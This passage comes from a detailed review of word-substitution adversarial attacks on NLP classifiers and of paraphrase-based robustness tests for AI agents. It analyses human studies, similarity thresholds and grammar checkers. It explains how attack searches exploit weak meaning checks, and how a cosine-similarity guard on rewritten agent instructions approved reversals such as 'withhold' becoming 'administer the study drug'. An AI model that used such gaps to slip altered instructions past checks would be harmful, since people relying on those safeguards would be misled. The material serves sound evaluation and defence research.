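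But "teen" has become "childish", so a program that extracts the kind of comedy the critic meant should now give a different answer. The more detailed the correct answer, the more of the original meaning a rewording has to keep. An agent that books flights needs the right day and airport, so a reworded request has to keep both.

Huang and colleagues found a mild form of this when they built an automatic filter for altered texts. They set a separate similarity threshold for each task, aiming to catch texts whose label had changed without discarding too many good ones. The threshold was 0.87 for sentiment, 0.90 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.91 for deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Texts could change the most without a change of label in the sentiment task, although the differences between tasks are small.

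### False alarms among the recorded failures

Huang and colleagues also asked people to check whether the recorded failures were the software's fault. They took five datasets covering these three tasks and altered 400 texts from each with each of four methods, one of which was BAE. Of the resulting 8,000 test cases, 3,262 made a BERT-based model fail. They drew 100 failures from each dataset and had three workers, all native English speakers with university degrees, judge each one. The workers did the model's task themselves and rated, from 1 to 5, how close the two versions were in meaning and how natural the new one was.

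Of these 500 failures, 71% had changed the meaning and 57% were unnatural. In 44%, the label most workers chose differed from the answer key, and Huang and colleagues counted these as false alarms. These percentages cover only the failures, and the share of bad items among all 8,000 test cases may well be lower.

The totals reported by Huang and colleagues imply that at least 27% of the failures changed the meaning but kept the label, so these would pass a check on the label and fail a check on the meaning. That minimum is 71% minus 44%, which assumes that every false alarm also changed the meaning. Huang and colleagues put this group at 11%, which doesn't fit their own totals.

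Discarding every unnatural text would have reduced the share of failures with a changed meaning only from 71% to about 65%. Of all the failures, 71% changed the meaning, 57% read unnaturally, and 15% had neither problem. This means 85% had at least one problem and 43% had both. The remaining 28% with a changed meaning still read naturally, and they made up about 65% of the natural texts, which were 43% of all failures.

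The true share of false alarms is probably a little below 44%. Huang and colleagues define a false alarm as a case where the correct label has changed and the model gives the new one. If there are only two labels and the correct one has changed, a model that doesn't give the old label must give the new one. But two of the five datasets have three labels, for whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. If the correct label changes from "follows" to "neither" and the model answers "contradicts", the answer key and the model are both wrong, so the case is not a false alarm.

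People also found some of these judgements hard. In 66 cases, the workers chose a new label but rated the two meanings as close, and Huang and colleagues had two experienced annotators check them. Their example of a flawless test case is also debatable. The original task is to decide whether "A man is taking a shower" follows from a description of a man under a running shower, and the altered statement has "taking a bath" instead. Some readers would accept this change, but a strict reader would say that the man is not in a bath.

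A filter that scores both meaning and naturalness reduced the share of false alarms from 44% to 26%, so about a quarter of the failures that passed the filter were still not reliable evidence against the model.

### Good grammar

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, a free proofreading program that relies largely on hand-written rules. It found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were kinds of errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, wrong verb forms after "to" rose from 2 to 123, and wrong forms after words like "can't" rose from 25 to 328. The meaning is still obvious in examples of these errors such as "don't really want to knew" and "i can't compares".

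Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the same program on their altered texts, and it found errors in only 17.7% of them. Their participants said that the attacks had introduced errors into 40.6%. Part of the gap may arise because people count strange word choices as grammar errors, in which case the two methods measure somewhat different things. For example, TextFooler once changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but breaks no rule of grammar. Morris and colleagues prefer an automatic checker because grammar follows rules, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that a checker can't replace human judgement.

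Checking for good grammar or natural wording would not pick out the texts that kept their meaning. CLARE and BAE introduced the fewest errors, at 16.4% and 29.0%, but got the lowest scores for meaning. TextFooler introduced errors into half its texts and had the third-best score. This is roughly what one would expect. Language models pick words that fit the sentence, whereas an attack that uses a word's nearest neighbours may replace "know" with "knew", which breaks the grammar but barely changes the meaning. This explanation is incomplete, though, because BERT-Attack also takes its words from a language model, yet participants found more new errors in its texts than in any others.

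### Natural wording

Researchers usually test naturalness by asking people whether a computer has altered a text. Morris and colleagues mixed original film-review sentences with versions altered by TextFooler, and judges correctly told which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants suspected 60.33% of altered texts and 21.43% of originals. People can therefore often detect these attacks, but their suspicion doesn't reliably show whether the meaning has changed.

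Tonni and colleagues reprint two examples of this from the earlier experiment. In one, half of the ten judges thought a computer had altered a sentence that began "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue", although it was the critic's own wording. In the other, nine of ten judges accepted the critic's phrase "something really rather special" as human writing, and nine of ten accepted TextFooler's version, "something really rather singular". The second version reads just as well, but "singular" can mean merely unusual, and the critic meant that the film was good.

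Tonni and colleagues then collected 3,715 ratings of film-review sentences on a finer scale, from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text unaided) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Originals averaged 2.05 and altered texts 2.42. For altered texts, 27% of the ratings were 4 or 5, far below the 60% in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, where participants had to choose between "human" and "computer". If every rating above 1 counts as suspicion, the figure rises to 71%, closer to the earlier result, but 61% of the ratings for originals also count as suspicious.

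One attack in this study adds typing errors. Raters found its texts more suspicious than TextFooler's, with average suspicion scores of 2.55 and 2.24 respectively. Readers can usually work out the intended word from a misspelling, whereas a smooth synonym swap may hide what the author wrote. A tester who selected texts by how natural they looked would tend to keep the swaps and discard the typos. However, the attack could misspell up to half the words in a sentence, and a text with a single typo might have raised less suspicion.

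Across the whole study, suspicion was almost unrelated to how similar the altered text was to its original. Correlations with eleven automatic similarity measures ranged from −0.14 to 0.02. Many of those measures mainly count shared words, so this is weak evidence about meaning.

Suspicion seems to depend on whether a text makes sense. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found "not clear" and 25.5% of those they found "very clear". But replacing "powerful" with "terrible" changes a text's meaning without making it less clear.

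In the same study, Dyrmishi and colleagues seem to have reversed the answers about grammar. They report that participants suspected texts with grammar errors less often than texts without them (44.6% against 73.0%). But their questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. Under that reading, participants suspected ungrammatical texts more often, as one would expect.

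### Which property a test needs

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible*, distinguish four uses of altered texts: exposing security problems, evaluating how a model handles varied inputs, explaining a model's decisions, and adding training data. They argue that each use should have its own requirements and that most earlier work mixed the uses together.

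Chen and colleagues mainly consider a person who wants to get an abusive message past an automatic filter. Readers must still understand the abuse, but it doesn't matter if they notice strange spelling. Chen and colleagues therefore put preserving the harmful meaning ahead of keeping changes small and grammar correct. Only the part of the meaning that serves the attacker's purpose has to survive, and by that standard the synonym attacks often failed. Raters scored how well the abuse in a post had survived, using a scale from 0 to 2. TextFooler, a synonym attack, averaged 0.87, while an attack that misspells words averaged between 1.03 and 1.45, depending on its settings.

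Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better if they look natural. Tonni and colleagues argue this more strongly, noting that a fake review has to convince shoppers as well as get past a filter, and that people learn to recognise phishing emails by their mistakes. An attacker needs natural wording only when the text has to deceive its readers.

A typo can be a fair test of whether a system can handle ordinary users, even if it fails a spelling check. A customer who types "refnud" still wants a refund, and a system that can't cope with that has a real problem. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of early attacks, accepts misspelled words and broken syntax only in texts meant to make a model more robust, because people and grammar checkers notice them easily. That rule makes sense for covert attacks, but this kind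 of tester isn't trying to deceive anyone. Such errors are also plentiful. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) describes a program that extracted more than 600,000 character-level changes from texts that people had written.

Typos also need to be checked for changes in meaning. Character-level attacks generally assume that the meaning stays the same without testing this, as *Perturbations in the Wild* points out. The assumption is safe only if readers can tell what the writer intended. Readers can correct "refnud", but if "your refund is now due" becomes "your refund is not due", they see a correct sentence with the opposite meaning. Similarly, a wrong digit in an order number may identify another order.

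According to the 2019 survey, a perturbation must not change the "should-be" output, but few of the attacks it reviewed had taken this into account. Any test that reuses the original answer key has to meet this condition. A grammar check can't show whether a text meets it, and a reader who sees only the altered version can't tell either. Someone has to work out the correct answer to the altered text and compare it with the original answer.

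## Why automatic checks let changed meanings through

Most attacks relied on automatic constraints to reject swaps that changed the meaning. Chiang and Lee tested the most common constraints and found that each one let through changes it should have stopped.

### Cosine similarity and thresholds

The similarity filters compare vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words or sentences. If each vector is pictured as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

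$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The dot product $u \cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|u\|$ is the length of the vector $u$. For the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

The check accepts a swap if this score meets a minimum threshold. A threshold of 0.5 allows angles up to 60°, 0.9 allows up to about 26°, and 0.98 allows up to about 11°. Raising the threshold rejects more bad swaps but also more good ones, and no threshold can separate the two if their scores overlap heavily.

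### Where the replacement words came from

PWWS has no similarity threshold, so it preserves meaning only if it picks a WordNet synonym for the right sense of the word. "Recommend" can mean to express a good opinion of something, with the synonym "commend", or to push for something, with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". In the review "I highly recommend it", only "commend" keeps the meaning, but PWWS pools the synonyms for all the senses and can just as easily choose "urge".

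Chiang and Lee counted how often this happened in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT model that sorts news articles by topic. They used a program to identify the sense of each original word, then checked whether the replacement was a synonym for that sense. Of 26,600 swaps, 75.4% used a synonym for a different sense and 20.2% used one for the right sense. Most of the rest only changed the word's form, for example from a verb to a noun. In one article, a scientist had analysed a poisoned politician's "blood", which the attack changed to "lineage". The program sometimes makes mistakes, so these percentages are approximate. But raters in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted only 13% of PWWS swaps in context, which suggests the problem is real.

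Chiang and Lee found that few of a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space were synonyms. For words that TextFooler had changed, they looked up the 30 nearest neighbours in the embedding space that the attack uses. On average, only about one of the 30 was a WordNet synonym in any sense, 0.22 were synonyms in the sense used in the text, and another 1.55 were other forms of the same word. The neighbours of "team" included "squad", but also "appliance", "chore" and "computers". BERT's top 30 predictions contained even fewer synonyms, about 0.4 with the original word hidden and 0.7 with it visible.

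Chiang and Lee regard the remaining words, about 27 in 30, as mostly unrelated to the original, though they didn't ask people to rate them. WordNet is probably too strict a standard for judging this. Under the same classification, only 0.8% of the swaps in TextFooler's successful attacks on BERT were right-sense synonyms, or 9% if wrong-sense synonyms and changed word forms are included. Yet Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps. Unless the two samples differed a great deal, the raters must have accepted many words that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms.

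### What the filters missed

A poor list of candidate replacements does no harm if a later filter rejects the bad ones. To test the word-similarity filter, Chiang and Lee mixed synonyms that matched the original word's sense with one other kind of replacement at a time, then measured how well a similarity threshold separated the two. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the results for all possible thresholds. It is 1 for perfect separation and, by their account, 0.5 for guessing.

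| Right-sense synonyms mixed with | Separation (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter does well on antonyms because this embedding space was built to push them apart. TextFooler still changed "beautifully" to "terribly" using the same space. The filter barely separates "commend" from "urge" because both are synonyms of "recommend". The last figure is below chance because a word is usually closer to its other forms than to its synonyms, so a higher threshold favours swaps like "vote" to "voted".

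Sentence encoders can give high similarity scores to texts whose meaning has changed. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per article with a single kind of substitute and measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, as TextFooler does. Texts with antonyms scored about the same as texts with synonyms. Texts with random common words still scored roughly 0.80 or more, and many attacks set their minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower. Two encoders trained further on people's similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better, but two stronger general-purpose encoders had much the same weakness as the Universal Sentence Encoder.

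A strict threshold for sentence similarity doesn't guarantee that an attack preserves meaning. In the versions that Hauser and colleagues ran, BAE required a similarity of at least 0.936 and BERT-Attack only 0.2, yet raters scored BAE's swaps lower for preserving meaning.

The weakness comes from how encoders learn. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces it to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it. "Open" and "closed" have opposite meanings, but both are used to describe shops, doors and accounts, so their vectors end up close together. Negation causes a similar problem. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), an encoder rated a sentence as more similar to its negation (0.95) than to its paraphrase (0.89). Encoders don't always fail this way, though. In *Sentence Smith*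 (2025), which tests them with small controlled edits, negation caused errors in 29% of cases.

Software for AI agents now uses the same kind of check. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a guard that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because the harmful edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 and the faithful rewrites between 0.869 and 0.993. The guard did worst on edits that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity.

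These checks fail partly because reversing an instruction may take a single new word, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly all of them. Frias therefore also compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two best encoders gave the paraphrase the higher score 79% to 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing, while the guard's own encoder did little better than chance. Some encoders can therefore distinguish reversals from paraphrases, but the best threshold shifts with the number of changed words, and putting one of the strong encoders into the guard did not fix the problem. The study is small, with one deployed guard and one person labelling the texts.

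Grammar checkers also miss errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and used a rule to make their verbs ungrammatical, changing "Michael Phelps won the gold medal" to "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal", for example. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text, and none in the Phelps text.

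### How a search exploits the gaps

A checker that is right most of the time can still fail badly inside an attack, because the search continues until some version both fools the classifier and passes the checker. Changing the meaning of a text is a good way to change the classifier's answer, since a working classifier should respond to such a change. Any meaning change that the checker misses therefore gives the search an easy way to succeed.

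*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example in which a classifier decides whether a statement follows from the sentence "Two bearded men sit side by side." The classifier correctly labels "Two men are sitting down" as following from it. The attack changes the statement to "Two women are standing down", which the classifier correctly labels a contradiction. The Universal Sentence Encoder gives the two statements a similarity score of 0.93, so an attack that uses this score to check meaning would record a failure by the classifier, even though the encoder made the mistake. Morris calls this a second-order adversarial example.

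To find out how often automatic checkers accept changed meanings, Morris attacked the checkers directly, replacing at least three words with antonyms and looking for versions they still accepted. Ordinary attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as these attacks did at the same threshold. Morris infers that most of the successful attacks in the literature may really preserve meaning.

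The comparison only weakly supports that. The ordinary attack took its synonyms from WordNet, apparently without matching the sense, and Morris counted all its successes as genuine without having people read them. The attack on the checker had to use three antonyms, although one is often enough to reverse a sentence's meaning. Morris also cites the earlier human ratings as showing that meaning survived about 65% of the time. That figure seems to be TextFooler's average rating of 3.28 divided by the maximum of 5, which is not the share of texts that kept their meaning.

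A checker's accuracy on a fixed sample did not predict how well it held up against a search in Morris's comparison of the Universal Sentence Encoder with BERTScore, which matches two texts word by word. On a fixed set of sentences with synonyms or antonyms swapped in, BERTScore was better at telling synonym swaps from antonym swaps (0.710 against 0.635, where 0.5 is chance). Against a search, the encoder held up better in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset. Morris suspects that BERTScore works well with one or two changed words and less well with more.

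TextFooler's code also applies looser checks than its paper describes. The paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but the real value is 0.5, according to notes in TextAttack's source code. The part-of-speech rule allows nouns to replace verbs, which may be how "forces us to confront" became "vigour we to confronted" in one review. TextAttack's version of the attack also skips the sentence check for texts shorter than 15 words, such as "Perfect performance by the actor".

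For longer texts, the sentence check allowed an angle of up to 28.6° per swap (a cosine of 0.878). The limit was this strict only by accident, because Jin and colleagues' code leaves out a division by π. With the correct formula, the same setting would have allowed 90°.

More importantly, Hauser and colleagues noticed that the code compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original, so small steps can add up. Two steps of 28.6° can take a text 57° from the original, a cosine of only 0.54.

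Hauser and colleagues measured how much this mattered. As published, TextFooler fooled BERT on 85% of news articles. With the sentence check removed, the rate was 89%, so the check had stopped very few attacks. When they kept the threshold but compared every version with the original text, the rate fell to 25%. On Yelp reviews, the same correction reduced it from 90% to 49%.

### Stricter thresholds

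Morris and colleagues tried to improve TextFooler by using human judgments to set its thresholds. They first asked crowd workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set a minimum word similarity of 0.9. They then generated attacks at five sentence similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had ten workers rate whether each of 100 examples per threshold preserved the original meaning. At 0.98, the average answer was "agree". This threshold applies to a BERT-based encoder, so it isn't comparable to the 0.878 that TextFooler used with the Universal Sentence Encoder. The new attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's search and also rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds new errors.

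TFAdjusted's success rate was far lower. The table shows the percentage of attempts that fooled BERT, first for the two full attacks and then for TFAdjusted with one rule removed. MNLI involves the same kind of task as SNLI.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
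| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 | 15.4 |

Most of the drop in the attack's success came from the word threshold. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of long film reviews, slightly more than TextFooler did, although the text still had to pass the grammar check and a sentence threshold of 0.98. A long review gives the attack many words to try, and the sentence encoder evidently accepted enough of the changes for it to succeed.

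On the three review datasets, average ratings for meaning preservation rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18. The rise was partly by design, because Morris and colleagues chose the threshold to reach an average of about 4. Even with an average of 4, some texts may still have changed meaning.

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust" to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But a low success rate can also mean that the rules allowed few substitutions. On single-sentence film reviews, the average number of queries fell from 77 to 27. Just ranking the words takes about 20 queries per sentence, so the attack probably tested only a handful of altered versions of each sentence.

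Hauser and colleagues object that the new thresholds also reject swaps that people accept. In their study, raters were more likely to accept a swap when the word or sentence similarity was high, but they also accepted some swaps that scored below 0.9. With a word threshold of 0.7 and a sentence threshold of 0.85 on the Universal Sentence Encoder, TextFooler's search fooled BERT on 23% of news articles and 43% of Yelp reviews. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 and 0.90 reduced these rates to 8% and 11%. BERT's apparent robustness depends heavily on the thresholds, and no threshold keeps all the good swaps and excludes all the bad ones.

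Chiang and Lee make a different criticism, based on their results on word forms and LanguageTool. A high word threshold favours other forms of the same word, and the grammar checker misses many of the errors they cause. Among TFAdjusted's successful attacks, they found many swaps like "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". Morris and colleagues report that none of TFAdjusted's texts contained new grammatical errors, but they measured this with LanguageTool, which had already been used to filter the texts, so the result was almost certain to be zero.

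This second objection is about grammar more than meaning, since most readers would still understand "world oil marketed". But a model's failure on such text is weak evidence about how it handles well-formed English.

### Better searches or looser rules

Loose constraints also made attacks hard to compare. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for GeneticAttack, but the attacks differed in both their search methods and their constraints. GeneticAttack required a word similarity of 0.75, whereas TextFooler required only 0.5, so the higher rate did not necessarily mean that TextFooler searched better.

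Morris and colleagues compared the search methods of GeneticAttack and TextFooler on single-sentence film reviews, using the same constraints for both. Under TextFooler's constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%. Under TFAdjusted's constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. GeneticAttack's search was slightly better in both cases, though it used more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints.

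Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, extended the comparison to ten search variants and three sets of rules, each with its own source of replacement words and its own filters. On film reviews, the success rate against BERT ranged from 17% to 22% with words from TextFooler's embedding space and stricter filters than TextFooler's. It ranged from 53% to 66% with the lexical database WordNet and from 49% to 82% with HowNet, another such database. The best search in the embedding space therefore did much worse than the weakest search with either database. Within the embedding space, changing words in random order worked as well as using TextFooler's ranking (17.6% against 17.0%).

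An attack's success rate depends partly on how strictly the automatic check screens out changed meanings. Anyone who loosens that check can report a stronger attack, or a weaker model, without learning anything new about the model.

### Attacks written by people

If automatic checks either admit bad swaps or discard good ones, people might be better at finding valid attacks. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowd workers to try. The workers edited film reviews and could only replace words, one at a time. After each change, they saw the new output of a RoBERTa classifier, a close relative of BERT. The screen also highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's prediction.

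The workers fooled the classifier in 86% of cases when they could make any substitution, but on only 48.8% of 170 reviews when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews, and only 58% of the successful attacks, or roughly 28% of all the reviews, had kept the original sentiment. TextFooler fooled the classifier on 99.4% of the same reviews and kept the sentiment in 93% of its successes. However, the workers' attacks that kept the sentiment needed only about 11 queries on average, compared with 515 for TextFooler.

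Mozes and colleagues conclude from this that people can produce many attacks that preserve meaning. But their raters judged only sentiment and naturalness, so the evidence supports the weaker claim that many of these attacks preserve the sentiment label. In one review that called a film "one of the dullest movies", a worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and TextFooler changed it to "neatest". Raters still considered both versions very negative, presumably because of the rest of the review, but neither word means "dullest".

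TFAdjusted provides better evidence that valid attacks exist, even if they are much rarer than the early success rates implied. In one success reported by Morris and colleagues, BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive after the attack changed "film" to "films". The critic is still advising people not to watch, so this time BERT was wrong.

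## What a reworded agent instruction has to keep the same

An agent instruction has to keep much more of its meaning than a film review does for the correct answer to stay the same. For example, if rewording a request to book a flight changes the day, the destination or the price limit, a different booking may be correct.

Consider the request "Cancel my Thursday flight to Boston and book one on Friday that leaves before noon and costs no more than $300." Suppose three Friday flights have seats left: one at 9:40 for $340, one at 11:15 for $280 and one at 12:20 for $210. Only the 11:15 meets both conditions, so the grader checks for a cancelled Thursday reservation and a new reservation on the 11:15. If a tester rewords the request and keeps this grader, the rewording has to meet six requirements:

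- The goal, meaning what the customer wants done, stays the same. "Find one on Friday" asks for information and not for a booking.
- The parameters and limits stay the same. These are the names, dates and amounts, together with conditions such as "before noon".
- The permissions stay the same. The customer has allowed the agent to spend up to $300 and to give up the Thursday seat, and nothing more.
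- The task stays solvable, so the agent still has at least one permitted route to a correct result. If the rewording leaves out "Friday" and the agent has no way to ask, it can only guess.
- The difficulty stays about the same. "No more than half of the $600 I paid last time" sets the same limit but adds a calculation.
- The grader still agrees with the instruction. It accepts every result that is correct under the new wording, and no others.

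A careful reader can check whether the goal, parameters and permissions stayed the same by comparing the original instruction with the reworded one. Whether the task is still solvable, equally difficult and consistent with the grader also depends on the tools, the database and the answer key.

### Three small changes to the booking

If "before noon" becomes "around noon", a sensible agent may well book the 12:20 flight, which leaves closer to noon than the 11:15 and costs $70 less. The grader then records a failure, which is a false alarm. An agent that books the 11:15, which is arguably "around noon" too, still passes, so two agents that both followed the instruction get different scores.

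If a test rewords "cancel my Thursday flight" as "change my Thursday flight", the customer can still end up on the same replacement flight. But the agent may now edit the old reservation, leaving one record in the database when the grader checks for two, a cancelled reservation and a new one. The rewording also changes what the customer has permitted. A customer who says "cancel" has agreed to give up the Thursday seat, while one who says "change" probably expects to keep it until the agent has found a replacement.

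Dropping the fare limit makes the 9:40 flight for $340 correct too. An agent that takes the cheapest flight allowed still books the 11:15 and passes, while one that takes the earliest flight books the 9:40 and fails. A tester who assumes the rewording kept the meaning would conclude that the second agent is more brittle.

Whether dropping the fare limit changes the correct booking also depends on the database. If the 9:40 were full, the 11:15 would be the only morning flight available, and the correct booking would be the same with or without the limit. The rewording would then be outcome-preserving even though it changed the meaning of the request.

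This can be put more exactly. For a given starting state, let $C(d)$ be the set of final states that are correct for instruction $d$, and let $G$ be the set that the grader accepts. Rewording $d$ as $d'$ is outcome-preserving if

$$C(d') = C(d)$$

A false alarm occurs when the agent reaches a state in $C(d')$ that is not in $G$. An undeserved pass occurs when it reaches a state in $G$ that is not in $C(d')$. Loosening a limit adds states to $C(d')$, which creates false alarms. Tightening a limit can cause both errors. For example, if "before noon" becomes "before eleven", no Friday flight meets both the time and price limits. An agent that correctly books nothing then fails, while an agent that books the 11:15 flight passes even though it broke the new time limit.

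### Common transformations

Testers often draw their changes from a fixed list. Gupta lists nine, covering synonyms, paraphrase, grammatical voice, the order of conditions, splitting or merging instructions, irrelevant details, corrections, date formats and relative dates. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) apply eight to a set of science problems. They paraphrase the text, reorder it, lengthen it, shorten it, place it in an academic setting, place it in a business setting, contrast it with another scenario, or leave it alone.

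| Change | Does the meaning stay the same? | How it could spoil a booking task |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same text again) | Yes | It can't, so any difference is run-to-run variation |
| Synonyms | Only if they fit the context | "Book" becomes "hold" |
| Paraphrase | Only if it is accurate | "Before noon" becomes "around noon" |
| Active to passive voice | Usually | "My flight was to be cancelled" reads as a complaint |
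| New order | Only if the order carries no information | "Cancel, then book" becomes "book, then cancel" |
| Splitting or merging | Usually | The fare limit attaches to the wrong flight |
| Shortening | Only if it removes padding | The fare limit disappears |
| Lengthening | No, though the request may be the same | An explanation gives away a step |
| Irrelevant detail | No, though the request may be the same | "I usually fly at nine" reads as a preference |
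| Correction | The final request can be the same | The agent books before the correction arrives |
| Academic or business setting | Yes for most calculations | A business trip brings in company travel rules |
| Contrast with another scenario | No | The agent acts on the other scenario |
| New date format | Only if it is unambiguous | 5 January becomes 1 May |
| Relative date | Only if the agent knows today's date | "Tomorrow" refers to no particular day |

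Several of these problems could arise in one of Gupta's sample tasks, "Book the cheapest flight from LON to PAR on 2026-01-05 for Bob." The sample database contains two flights, for $500 and $300, and the grader checks for a confirmed reservation on the cheaper one in Bob's name. In everyday speech "hold" can mean "book", but one of Gupta's travel tools only places a temporary hold, so an agent that obeyed "hold the cheapest flight" would not make a confirmed reservation.

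Rewriting the date as "05/01/2026" can also change the task. Many readers would take it to mean 5 January, but most Americans would take it to mean 1 May, when the sample database has no flights. Another sample task involves a meeting on 2026-01-01, where the same change is harmless because the day and month are the same number. A relative date such as "tomorrow" would work only if the agent's prompt included today's date, because none of the four travel tools returns it.

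Gupta does not describe checking whether the reworded tasks kept their meaning, and the benchmark is small enough for a few altered tasks to affect the results. The experiment used 20 tasks and ran each one eight times per model at each level of perturbation. Gemini 2.0 Flash had only 14 fewer successes at the medium level than on the original tasks. If every run of a task used the same rewording, two tasks whose meaning had changed could produce 16 failures, more than the whole drop.

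It is also unclear which changes the medium level contained. Gupta's formal definition adds paraphrases and corrections only at a heavier level, which the experiment did not test, but the description of the experiment puts both at the medium level. By that description, the light level used synonyms, new date formats and reordered conditions, and the success rate fell most steeply there. Two of these mild-looking changes can easily alter a parameter.

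The study by de Zarzà and colleagues has a similar inconsistency. In the abstract, they describe all eight transformations as "semantic-preserving", but in the method section they call the contrastive one a "semantic-altering control" and say they included it as a stress test. It was also the only transformation that lowered the average score of all seven models, by between 0.09 and 0.45. This weakness may be universal, as they present it, but it is a weakness in handling added distractions rather than a failure to treat equivalent problems alike.

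The result is harder to interpret because the score is the cosine similarity between the model's solution and a reference solution, which measures resemblance and not correctness. If a model answers correctly but also discusses the contrasting scenario, its solution will be less like the reference, so its score can fall even though the model made no error.

The unchanged problem is the most useful item on De Zarzà and colleagues' list, because it shows how much the score moves when nothing has been reworded. They ran each version only once, with settings that let the output vary. Their main robustness figure leaves out the unchanged problems and does not subtract the variation those problems revealed. They mention manual validation of the transformed texts but give no details. The test covered 19 problems and the models had no tools, so it is evidence about how models explain solutions more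 than about how agents carry out instructions.

### Paraphrases written by a language model

Rabanser and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks in which an agent may have to browse the web, read files and combine several facts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. The researchers then used a ratio, $R_{\text{prompt}}$, to compare each model's success on the paraphrases with its success on the originals.

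The paraphrases came in four strengths. The main results use the "naturalistic" one, which imitates hurried typing with abbreviations, sentence fragments, small typos and asides. On τ-bench, the simulated customer also had instructions to keep the paraphrase's style in later messages. The test therefore measures the combined effect of careless typing and different wording.

Scores varied widely between models when instructions were reworded, whereas most models scored close to 1 when tools timed out, returned errors or changed format. Rewording lowered the scores of most leading models only a little on τ-bench, but several dropped markedly on GAIA.

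Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models cope with real technical failures but stumble over phrasing. The two disturbances were far from equal in strength, though. In the pseudocode for the fault test, the program interferes with 20% of tool calls, then makes up to three recovery attempts of its own, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that still return a fault to the agent is

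$$0.20 \times 0.70 \times 0.50 \times 0.30 = 0.021$$

or about one call in 48. The agent can then try the call again itself. Rewording, by contrast, affected every task. The comparison shows that this dose of rewording distinguished the models better than this dose of faults, which is a weaker claim than that models handle faults well and phrasing badly.

The difference between the benchmarks also has more than one plausible explanation. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench leaves an agent few valid actions, so a slight misreading has little effect, while on GAIA it can lead the agent to run a different web search. Another explanation is that a paraphrase can alter a detail of a GAIA question and make the stored answer wrong, which matters because the agent's answer has to match that short stored answer almost exactly.

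How often that happened is unknown, because the checks on the paraphrases were minimal. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve all the original information. A program then removed formatting artefacts from the output and discarded any paraphrase shorter than 10 characters. The protocol does not have a person or a model compare the paraphrase with the original. "Book flight" has 11 characters, so it would pass the length check even if the original had asked for more.

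The examples printed by Rabanser and colleagues show some drift in meaning, although they state that all the variations "preserve exact semantic meaning". In one original instruction, a customer flying from New York to Seattle would "like to depart after 11 AM" and will have "3 checked bags". In one rewording, the customer wants "nothing before 11 AM" and will have "a few bags with me---three total". The preference has become a firm limit, and bags "with me" could be hand luggage. If the correct reservation lists three checked bags, an agent that books none has still read the reworded request reasonably. This example comes from the "strong" setting, not the one used for the main results, but both settings relied on the same checks.

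### A paraphrase that makes the question easier

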